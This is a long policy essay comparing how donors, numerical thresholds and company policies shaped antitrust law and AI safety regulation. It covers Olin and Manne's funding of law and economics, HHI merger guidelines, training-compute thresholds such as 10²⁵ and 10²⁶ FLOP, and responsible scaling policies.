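Businesses had a more direct interest in the law than most foundations did. A company that might one day face a lawsuit to break it up stood to benefit from a legal profession more sceptical of such suits, and the $10,000 that Manne requested in his antitrust appeal was a small price for that benefit.

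Manne described his work to donors in less neutral terms than he used with judges. In an early annual report quoted by Butler, his center promised to avoid "the monotonous political liberalism that has biased academic economics". Ash and colleagues found that the 1982 report quoted an appeals judge who felt the course had helped in deciding at least part of the case in half the cases from the previous six months. But Manne held his views before he had these donors, so the companies were probably choosing a teacher they already agreed with rather than changing what he taught.

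Sources disagree about how early this relationship began. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, argued that corporations and Chicago law and economics had supported each other since 1946. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Did Corporations Fund the Rise of Law and Economics in the 1940s* replied that the article did not document any corporate funding of the scholars concerned. Kolasky (2021) provides some evidence of such funding, reporting that Edward Levi helped raise money from Standard Oil of Indiana, International Harvester and Sears Roebuck for a research project he worked on with Aaron Director.

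By the 2000s, law and economics no longer had much in common with its conservative donors. Moderate liberals had become more numerous, as they were in academic economics, and the work had become so mathematical that many law professors could not follow it. In 2008 the Kauffman Foundation announced $10 million to revive the field, including $2.8 million for research at eight top law schools, according to Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* (2008). The foundation chose Robert Litan, a Democrat who had worked on antitrust in the Clinton administration, to lead the effort.

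*Fabians and Gramscians in law and economics* (Farrell, 2009) discusses Steven Teles's explanation for the drift. Olin gave money to institutions that were already respected, and their professors used it as they saw fit. When Manne became dean at George Mason in 1986, he instead dismissed every professor without tenure and rebuilt the faculty with people who shared his outlook. Teles concluded that Olin's approach gained more influence than Manne's but lost the ideological coherence that Manne's kept.

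Farrell thinks Olin got more for its money than this suggests. Litan considered law and economics politically neutral, but he worried that the response to the 2008 financial crisis might stifle risk-taking. Farrell doubts that a moderate Democrat would have seen that worry as neutral thirty years earlier. A diluted idea can spread further because people no longer recognise it as political. But when a reader asked whether law and economics had moved experts to the right or merely given them a vocabulary for a shift already under way, Farrell conceded that the two were nearly impossible to separate.

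### New America and Google

Barry Lynn's early work on monopoly attracted no such patrons. A few small foundations supported him, and he supplemented his income by writing for American Airlines' in-flight magazine, according to *Big Tech Is About to Spend a Ton of Money to Fight* (Mullins, 2019). His employer, the think tank New America, had richer donors. Google, its executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation had given it more than $21 million since 1999, the *New York Times* reported, and Schmidt had chaired its board until 2016.

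In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google about $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn published a statement praising the decision. Schmidt complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, and within days Lynn lost his position, though he could keep his office for a while to wrap up his work. That August, Lynn gave the *Times* the information for its story about his departure.

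Slaughter denied that Google's money was the reason and said that Lynn had repeatedly failed to be open and cooperative with colleagues. Google said it had not threatened to withdraw funding. But Slaughter's emails, as Washington Monthly describes them, strongly suggested that she had dismissed the team for angering Schmidt and endangering future gifts. In one, written a year earlier about a conference critical of Google, she told Lynn that he was "imperiling funding for others".

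The magazine was not neutral, since it had published Lynn's work for years, and Lynn may well have been a difficult colleague. Still, the timing supports his account, because New America had employed him for fifteen years and parted with him within days of a donor's complaint. Google also would not have needed to threaten anything if Slaughter was already worried about its next gift.

Lynn's group reopened as the independent Open Markets Institute the day after the news broke, in a rented shared office. The scandal illustrated his argument about corporate power, and larger donors soon took an interest in the cause. In 2019 the Economic Security Project, co-chaired by Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, set up a $10 million anti-monopoly fund. Its backers included George Soros's Open Society Foundations and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, the Omidyar Network, which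 also published outlines of possible antitrust cases against Google and Facebook in 2020.

In February 2022 the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Network announced more than $40 million for centres at Harvard, MIT and other universities to study alternatives to free-market economics. This resembled Olin's method, but Olin began funding scholarship before Reagan's election, and the new money came after Lina Khan had taken office. A sceptic could also point to the new donors' interests. Omidyar's fortune, for example, came from eBay, which competes with Amazon.

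### AI safety's donors

From early on, some of the same people funded both warnings about advanced AI and the companies building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relied on a small group of private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and that Thiel became the company's first investor.

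The largest donor now is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of another Facebook co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Transformer, it gave more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI between January 2024 and late 2025. That total covers universities, individual researchers and training programmes as well as non-profits. Even allowing for inflation, Coefficient probably spent more in those two years than Olin spent on law and economics in three decades.

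Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it for AI safety. American science agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute started a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research, whose contributors include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

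Much larger sums may come from shareholders in AI companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. OpenAI's non-profit parent received a stake worth about $130 billion when the company reorganised in October 2025, and promised an initial $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI. These pledges cover many causes, and nobody can yet say how much will reach AI safety. But if Anthropic's staff gave the field $200 million, a tenth of $2 billion, that alone would match what Coefficient spent in two years.

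The new money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna and more dependent on the value of the companies it studies. Some of that dependence exists already. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part, as did Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic organisation also funds AI safety research. Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his stake into a non-profit vehicle, so he would not profit personally from that part, but the causes he supports still might.

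Besides donating money and spending on elections, the companies pay for alignment research by hiring the people who do it. A typical doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Company researchers also have far more computing power, but their employer can withdraw it at any time. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years, but it dissolved the team ten months later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote when he left that it had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

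### One funder's views

Critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture". The complaint is partly about the field's shared intellectual background, but a dominant funder could make the uniformity worse. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one way of studying models' internal workings "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra and a co-author also noted, half in jest, that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

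This is only weak evidence of distortion. Researchers may have chosen the subject because it is interesting and they can do much of the work on small models without a company's permission. Large backers can also change their minds. Google DeepMind, which does not depend on Coefficient, cut back some of its own work on the subject in late 2025.

Coefficient's decisions to stop funding some work are better evidence. In 2024 it withdrew from several areas because its main donors wanted it to. Todd's list, which he published partly so that others could fill the gaps, included Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and the community around the LessWrong forum. Moskovitz indicated that he wanted fewer controversies to answer for. A donor is entitled to make that choice, but the field lost its main source of money for reaching Republicans shortly before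 they took control of the White House and both houses of Congress. With five donors of similar size, one donor's discomfort would have mattered much less.

### Criticising a paymaster

Slaughter's emails are a rare written record of the fear of losing money, since most people who hold back from criticising a donor leave none. But in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he believed the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI then apologised and released former staff from the promise.

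The episode shows that a company tried to buy silence, but not how many people would otherwise have spoken. The attempt matters for lawmaking because former employees are among the few people who can tell legislators whether a company follows its own safety policy.

No comparable demand by philanthropic donors is publicly known, and some of their recipients, such as Transformer, criticise them. But an editor may find it easier to criticise a funder than a researcher whose grant runs out in a year would. Olin's professors were safer still, because many had tenure and some held chairs that the foundation had already paid for and could not take back over an article it disliked. George Mason's donors, by contrast, could have withdrawn their money for almost any reason.

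### Research that companies will share

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff can influence research before anybody writes a paper. The former employee who described their reviews to Transformer said the reviews affected "what projects people are even willing to take on". A researcher who expects the company to block publication may see little point in spending months on an unflattering subject. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that staying insulated had since become harder.

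In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear once people are using a system, such as bias, declined. The companies may simply be doing the work they are best placed to do, since nobody else can test an unreleased model. But plaintiffs could also use evidence of harm to users, so companies have less reason to publish it.

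Outside evaluators face a milder form of the problem. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, does not take payment from companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access. In its August 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the report because the company had shared confidential information. The agreement let METR learn more about the model, but readers cannot be sure what the company would have refused to approve. A law giving evaluators a right of access would remove much of this difficulty, regardless of who funded them.

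### The case for patient money

Manne had tried a more broadly based approach before he had donors of his own. In 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law professors and economists to form a joint committee on law and economics. Its members included Ronald Coase, Robert Bork and the economist George Stigler, who doubted that it was needed. Gindis and Medema (2025) show in *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* that little came of it. The committee paid for one study, on companies' liability for defective products, and held a one-day conference about it at Stanford in 1969, but had no money for a second.

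Gindis and Medema attribute the committee's decline mainly to Manne turning his attention to his summer courses at Rochester. New leaders brought in a wider range of views but had less enthusiasm, and the associations let the committee lapse in 1975. By then Manne had concluded that he needed an organisation that he controlled and that had regular funding, and he had one in Miami.

Concentrated funding can therefore keep work going when established institutions are indifferent to it. Philanthropy Roundtable highly doubts that law and economics would have taken root as it did without Olin. That probably overstates Olin's role at Harvard, where professors had taught such courses for years before the first grant. The argument that a field depended on its donor is stronger for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which had paid for research into how earlier donors built new fields, began funding AI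 safety in 2015. Few universities or governments would have supported the same people then, and a committee representing all of computer science would probably have told them to work on something else.

But concentrated funding is dangerous if it isn't also patient. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, committed about $160 million in just over six months, some of it to AI safety. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November. Some recipients never got the money they were promised, and the managers of the bankruptcy sought to recover money already paid to others.

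## Turning an idea into a number: market concentration and training compute

Donors can keep people working on an idea for decades, but an official who wants to act on it still has to decide particular cases. A merger reviewer must tell two companies whether the government will sue. A developer's lawyer needs to know, preferably before training starts, whether a law will cover the finished model. They can answer these questions with a test that a junior employee can apply, but not with a general claim such as "concentrated power is harmful" or "advanced AI could be catastrophic."

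A numerical test also helps an agency answer accusations of favouritism when it sues one company and not another, because anyone can repeat the measurement. It lets legislators promise small businesses that a bill won't affect them. But officials tend to stop paying attention to whatever the test doesn't measure.

### Bork's case for a single goal

Robert Bork worked out the core of his argument in a 1966 article, later reprinted, twelve years before *The Antitrust Paradox* (Bork, *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act*, 2006). Much of it attacks Learned Hand, the judge behind the negligence formula. In 1945 Hand ruled that the aluminium company Alcoa was an illegal monopoly, partly because Congress in 1890 had worried about the "helplessness of the individual" before great accumulations of capital. Bork compared such open-ended judging to tennis with the net down, and complained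 that Hand never explained which individuals he meant or what a judge should do if protecting them made aluminium more expensive.

Bork then argued that Congress had never given judges this freedom. Congress wanted a flat ban on cartels, even though a cartel may keep small firms alive. It would tolerate a monopoly won through efficiency, although small rivals are just as helpless against that kind. Members who wanted to spare farm and labour organisations mostly proposed exempting them, rather than asking courts to balance their interests against those of consumers. Bork accepted that many members cared about farmers and small businesses, but he reasoned that if consumers win every conflict, the other interests never change the result and a judge can ignore them.

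That step made the theory usable in court. Judges now had to decide whether a practice increased wealth through efficiency or reduced it by restricting output, rather than what sort of economy Americans should have, and economists could testify about that narrower question. Bork began his 1978 book with the question of what the law is for and wrote, "Everything else follows from the answer we give" (quoted in *The Antitrust Consumer Welfare Paradox*).

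The history was the weaker half of the argument. Daniel Crane's *The tempting of antitrust* lists the leading criticisms, including that Bork misdescribed the record to reach a result he liked and quietly changed what "consumer welfare" meant. Suppose a merger saves two companies $10 million in costs but lets them raise prices. Customers who keep buying pay $5 million more, and customers who stop lose $1 million in benefits. Society is $9 million better off, while consumers are $6 million worse off. A judge who cares about total wealth would allow the merger, and one who cares about consumers would block it. Bork's 1966 definition, "the maximization of wealth or consumer want satisfaction", doesn't clearly separate total wealth from consumers' gains.

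### Sylvania and Reiter

The Supreme Court took up this way of thinking in a dispute between Sylvania, a television maker, and Continental, one of its retailers. According to the opinion in Collins's *Antitrust Law* (2014), a set of Yale course materials, Sylvania had only 1 or 2 percent of national sales in 1962. Hoping to attract better retailers, it cut the number that stocked its sets and let each sell only from approved locations. By 1965 its share was about 5 percent. Continental quarrelled with Sylvania over a new franchise a mile from one of Continental's shops, and began moving sets to an unapproved shop in Sacramento. Sylvania cancelled Continental's franchises, and Continental sued for damages under the Sherman Act.

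Continental had a strong precedent. In 1967, in a case about Schwinn bicycles, the Court had held that a manufacturer could not restrict where a retailer resold goods it had bought, whatever the manufacturer's reasons. A jury awarded Continental $591,505, which the law tripled.

A federal appeals court reversed the verdict in 1976, citing Bork's article. The Sling's *What Does the Supreme Court Have to Say About Consumer Welfare?*, a critic's survey of the cases, identifies the appeals court's ruling as the first decision to treat consumer welfare as the purpose of antitrust. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1977 and overruled *Schwinn*. Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that location rules reduce competition among shops selling one brand but may strengthen that brand against others. A shop has little reason to pay for demonstrations and repairs if customers can use them and then buy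 from a cheaper shop nearby. Powell cited Richard Posner on this point. One appeals judge had thought the law also protected the independence of small traders, whatever happened to prices. Powell replied that an antitrust policy separated from market considerations "would lack any objective benchmarks". An anniversary post from William & Mary Law School (2020) calls the decision a sea change in how the Court understood the Sherman Act.

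Under the *Schwinn* rule, a judge only had to ask who owned the bicycles. Powell replaced this simple test with a case-by-case inquiry into a restriction's effects, which is slow and expensive. He did so because nobody could explain why, as the old rule assumed, a change of ownership should alter the effect on competition, and most scholars had said so in print. Officials need a test they can justify as well as apply, and the Chicago School's scholarship supplied the justification for Powell's.

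Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court used Bork's phrase in *Reiter v. Sonotone Corp.* (1979). A woman who had bought a hearing aid sued the manufacturers for fixing prices, and they argued that only businesses could claim triple damages. The Court held that overcharged shoppers can sue too. Chief Justice Warren Burger called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription" in one sentence about its history. The shopper would have won without that sentence, but later courts quoted the phrase. The Sling points out that the Court had read the history quite differently in *Brown Shoe*, finding that Congress accepted occasional higher prices to keep small, local businesses. *Brown Shoe* concerned a different law, the merger statute that Congress amended in 1950, so both readings could be correct.

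The label was also good politics, because few politicians want to argue against helping consumers. In a speech defending the new approach, the Department of Justice announced a pamphlet to show the public that its Antitrust Division was "the consumer's best friend".

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard still rely mainly on its practical advantages. *The Goals of Antitrust* (2021) credits it with making the law coherent and more predictable, and Marar (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, warns that adding goals such as labour rights would politicise enforcement. Glick (2019), in *American Gothic*, argues that economists cannot credibly infer human well-being from prices and output, so the standard can't justify excluding other goals. Jonathan Kanter, while he ran the antitrust division, called the conflicting versions of the standard a "distraction" (*Assistant Attorney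 General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks New York City Bar Association*). Glick and Kanter have a point, but a judge who gives up the standard needs something else to apply. For merger cases, the neo-Brandeisians had an alternative that came from the Reagan administration.

### One merger under three sets of guidelines

In 1966 the Supreme Court stopped Von's Grocery from buying a rival in Los Angeles, although the two together had only 7.5 percent of sales. Companies planning a merger could not easily tell what would be safe. William Baxter's antitrust division offered them a measurement in the Department of Justice's *1982 Merger Guidelines* (1982), the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares of every company in a market:

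HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, which the department thought reflected their importance in joint attempts to raise prices. A merger between companies with shares a and b raises the index by (a + b)² − (a² + b²) = 2ab. The Von's merger, with shares of 4.3 and 3.2 percent, would have raised it by about 28 points, too little to concern the department under its new policy.

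Take a market of six companies with shares of 20, 20, 20, 20, 10 and 10 percent. The index is 4 × 400 + 2 × 100 = 1,800. If the two smallest merge, five equal companies remain, and the index is 5 × 400 = 2,000. The increase is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200.

| Guidelines | "Highly concentrated" market | Treatment of this merger |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800 | The department is likely to challenge it |
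| 2010 | HHI above 2,500 | It may raise concerns and often warrants scrutiny |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800 | The agencies presume it is illegal unless the companies rebut this |

In 1982 the department planned to challenge most mergers that left the index above 1,800 and raised it by 100 points or more. The companies could still argue, for example, that new competitors could enter easily. In 2010 the Department of Justice and the FTC raised the threshold for the top category to 2,500, which made the six-company market only "moderately concentrated". Within the top category, they presumed harm only if a merger raised the index by more than 200 points. This merger raises it by exactly 200, so it would have escaped the presumption even in a more concentrated market. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which Kanter and Lina Khan issued in 2023, returned to the thresholds of 1,800 and 100.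 It also presumes harm from mergers that create a company with more than 30 percent of a market and raise the index by more than 100. The merged company here would have only 20 percent, so this presumption wouldn't apply.

The 1982 and 2023 thresholds are nearly the same but serve different purposes. Baxter's staff used theirs to predict their own behaviour, and wrote that the guidelines did not set out how they would argue in court. Kanter and Khan tied theirs to a 1963 Supreme Court decision that allows courts to presume some mergers unlawful. Guidelines do not bind judges, but courts routinely cited the older thresholds, which gave the agencies a good argument for restoring them in 2023.

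Agencies can also leave a number in place and ignore it. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC and DOJ Release Final Revised Horizontal Merger Guidelines*, a law firm's note, cites the agencies' data showing that from 1999 to 2003 they rarely challenged a merger that left the index below 2,000 or raised it by less than 300. The guidelines then in force still had the lower thresholds from 1982. The six-company merger would probably have gone through. When the agencies raised the thresholds in 2010, they were partly bringing the guidelines closer to their existing practice.

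### What the index leaves out

To calculate a company's share, you first have to define the market. Since 1982 the agencies have asked whether a single seller of a group of products could profitably raise the price, usually by 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to something else, the agencies add that product to the market and ask again. Merging companies argue for a broad market because it lowers their shares. Suppose the two small companies persuade a judge to include enough tiny rivals to double total sales. Their shares fall from 10 to 5 percent, the increase falls from 200 points to 50, and the index after the merger is only a little above 500. The merger would then be safe under all three sets of guidelines, even though the companies' businesses had not changed.

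A start-up with no sales has a share of zero, so buying it doesn't change the index. Instagram had no revenue when Facebook bought it in 2012. The agencies can consider what a start-up might have become, but they have to argue from forecasts and emails instead of arithmetic, which makes such purchases easier to defend. The index also doesn't measure a company's political influence, the harm that most concerned Louis Brandeis, or its power over workers and suppliers. Large companies that expand into many separate markets benefit most from these omissions.

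In 2010 the agencies moved towards a measure that economists liked better for products that differ in quality or style. They asked how many of the customers who left one merging company after a price rise would go to the other, and what those sales were worth. This measure is closer to the actual harm and doesn't require defining a market, but it needs detailed data on prices, costs and customers. The 2023 guidelines describe the old presumption as "highly administrable", and an agency with a limited budget may reasonably choose the cruder measure.

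### Counting the computation in a training run

AI safety researchers had a harder measurement problem, because they wanted to identify dangerous models before anyone had built them. There was no model to test yet, but developers had to plan how much computation to buy. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that language models' errors in predicting text fell at a fairly steady rate as training computation grew. Computation was therefore a rough guide to how capable a model would be.

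Engineers train a language model on tokens, pieces of text that are typically a little shorter than a word. For each token, the model uses its parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, to predict what comes next. The prediction takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is therefore

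C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost ten times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but 4 percent below California's 10²⁶. Training the same model on about 1.7 trillion more tokens would put it over California's threshold but would hardly change what it could do.

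Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula should count only these active parameters, because the others add almost no computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion were active for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European line. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model well over it.

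### How the thresholds reached the statute book

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a threshold of computation could determine which models needed a licence. He said that this was the easiest method, but that the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved, and that he would prefer to define dangerous capabilities directly.

That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues offered 10²⁶ FLOP in *Frontier AI Regulation* as an example of where a simple definition might begin. The two dozen authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They included Jade Leung, now an adviser to the British government, and Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, who a year later published one of the strongest critiques of compute thresholds.

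President Biden's executive order on AI used the same figure three months later. Developers had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the order. The figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department replaced them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had done so.

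The European Union set its threshold by bargaining. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated particular uses of AI and barely considered general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted duties for all such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. In December 2023 negotiators settled on light duties for most models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission thought at the time that only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded that threshold. A company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the heavier duties to a model below the threshold or change the threshold without new legislation.

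Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10²⁵ or at 10²⁶. Both are round numbers close to the largest training runs of 2023, with 10²⁵ just below them and 10²⁶ above. But later drafters could copy a figure that already had official approval, much as courts had repeated the 1982 merger thresholds. California's SB 1047 used 10²⁶, together with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. SB 53 still kept 10²⁶, and a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 to require federal testing used it too.

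### Why a compute threshold ages

The agencies could return to a merger threshold after forty-one years because it is based on market shares, which are percentages. The index for five equal companies was 2,000 in 1982 and is still 2,000. But a compute threshold is an absolute amount, and how capable a model that amount can produce changes every year.

One reason is that algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen. At eight months per halving, computation needs would halve three times in two years. A developer could then match a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP with an eighth as much, 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the California law would not apply.

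Reinforcement learning has changed how much a given amount of computation can improve a model. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it attempt mathematics or programming problems many times and reward the attempts that succeed. California counts this computation, so an extra 5 percent would bring the 400-billion-parameter model within its law. But reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning far more than using the same computation to train it on additional text. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier in 2025.

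None of the thresholds includes the computation that customers use to run a finished model. Producing a token takes about 2 × N operations, so the example model would use 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to write a million tokens of reasoning about one problem. That is negligible compared with its training, but the added reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch estimated in 2023 that using ten to a hundred times more computation on each answer could make up for about ten times less computation in training. If so, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations could sometimes perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁶.

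Developers can also copy much of a large model's ability into a small one by training the small model on the large model's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 reasoning model to improve six smaller models. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. The heavy computation had gone into the larger model, and anyone could download the small ones.

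Frontier models keep using more training compute, so a fixed threshold also catches more and more models. Epoch had counted more than thirty above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many of those will be ordinary products by then, and a cleverly trained model below the threshold may be more dangerous than any of them.

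### Proposals to replace or supplement the number

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a threshold should only pick out models for a closer look, and that tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Baxter's department also conceded in 1982 that its cut-offs suggested more precision than economics could provide. A compute threshold can also be applied without first testing the model. If a law covered only models that had failed a test for dangerous skills, somebody would have to run the test to find out whether the law applied, and the developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to run it.

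A relative threshold would not become outdated as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that this would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. However, a developer would have to know how much computation its rivals had used, which they often keep secret, and a rival's announcement could suddenly change the developer's legal position.

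Governor Newsom's expert group on frontier AI, which reported in June 2025 after he vetoed SB 1047, considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures. It recommended combining compute with other measures, such as risk evaluation results and the number of people using a model. The EU can already do some of this, because the Commission can consider how many users a smaller model has when deciding whether that model poses systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has a large market impact once it reaches 10,000 registered business users.

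Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a larger change the same month, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate companies instead of models, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. A company that spends billions can't avoid the trigger by splitting its work among several smaller models, and many of the risks come from how a company operates, such as how well it protects its models from theft. SB 53 partly takes this approach, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she agreed with legislators on amendments that use the same figure. The version they had passed in June 2025 also addressed one of the gaps by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

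California's technology department must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. However, a bipartisan House proposal could leave it little to revise by suspending the state thresholds while Congress works on an alternative (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

### Who falls outside the AI thresholds

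A high compute threshold most visibly benefits small developers and university researchers, as legislators intended. SB 53 could not have attracted the support it did if it had covered every start-up in California. The threshold also benefits efficient developers, including some that legislators might have wanted to cover. DeepSeek's V3 fell below the European threshold because its engineers trained it efficiently, but efficient training doesn't make a model safer.

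A revenue threshold leaves out a different group, well-funded laboratories that sell nothing because they put all their money into research. Such a laboratory could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still avoid California's heaviest duties. Some laboratories were founded with plans to operate roughly this way.

Both measures leave out people harmed by ordinary AI systems. A program that screens job applicants unfairly may take less than a millionth of 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and its developer may be very small. Other laws can cover such a program, and a statute about catastrophic risk doesn't have to. But the first American laws written for frontier developers exclude most of the systems that AI ethics researchers study.

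## Turning company safety policies into legal duties

A threshold determines which developers a law covers, but lawmakers still have to decide what those developers must do. The idea that has spread furthest came from people who test AI models. They proposed that a company check each new model for dangerous capabilities and, if it finds any, stop until specified safeguards are in place. The idea went from a research paper to a state law in about twenty-eight months. The researchers wanted safeguards that matched the danger, but the American laws mostly require a company to write down the safeguards it considers sufficient and then follow them.

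### The first company policies

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023) separates tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, from tests of its propensity to use them harmfully, which the paper calls alignment. It proposes that companies or regulators use the results to decide whether to train a model further and whether to release it. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper.

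In September the evaluator METR turned the idea into a policy that a company could adopt. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a document in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Someone who helped METR develop the idea recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to create urgency. A company that has publicly said a model would be unsafe without a particular safeguard has a reason to build that safeguard early. But METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

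Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that a model directly caused and that might kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at higher levels required better security against theft and stricter controls on use.

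OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company chose its own risk categories and cut-offs, so a test result that delayed a release at one company might not delay it at another. The companies also judged their own compliance, sometimes with help from outside testers they invited. A company that broke its policy risked public embarrassment and perhaps some staff resignations.

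### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI in China and Samsung in South Korea, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

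That is a strong promise, but each company chose its own thresholds and no government could enforce them. In 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies, ten of them from the original sixteen. The commitments still helped lawmakers. Once most leading developers had published similar policies, legislators could require them without inventing anything, and a company that already had one could hardly call the requirement impossible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even as governments have lost interest in regulating AI more broadly.

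### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. To give these duties more detail, the European Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

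That chapter requires each signatory to write a framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Each signatory defines its own risk levels and explains why the risk it accepts is acceptable. The AI Office can reject that explanation because the act, not the company's framework, imposes the duty to reduce systemic risk.

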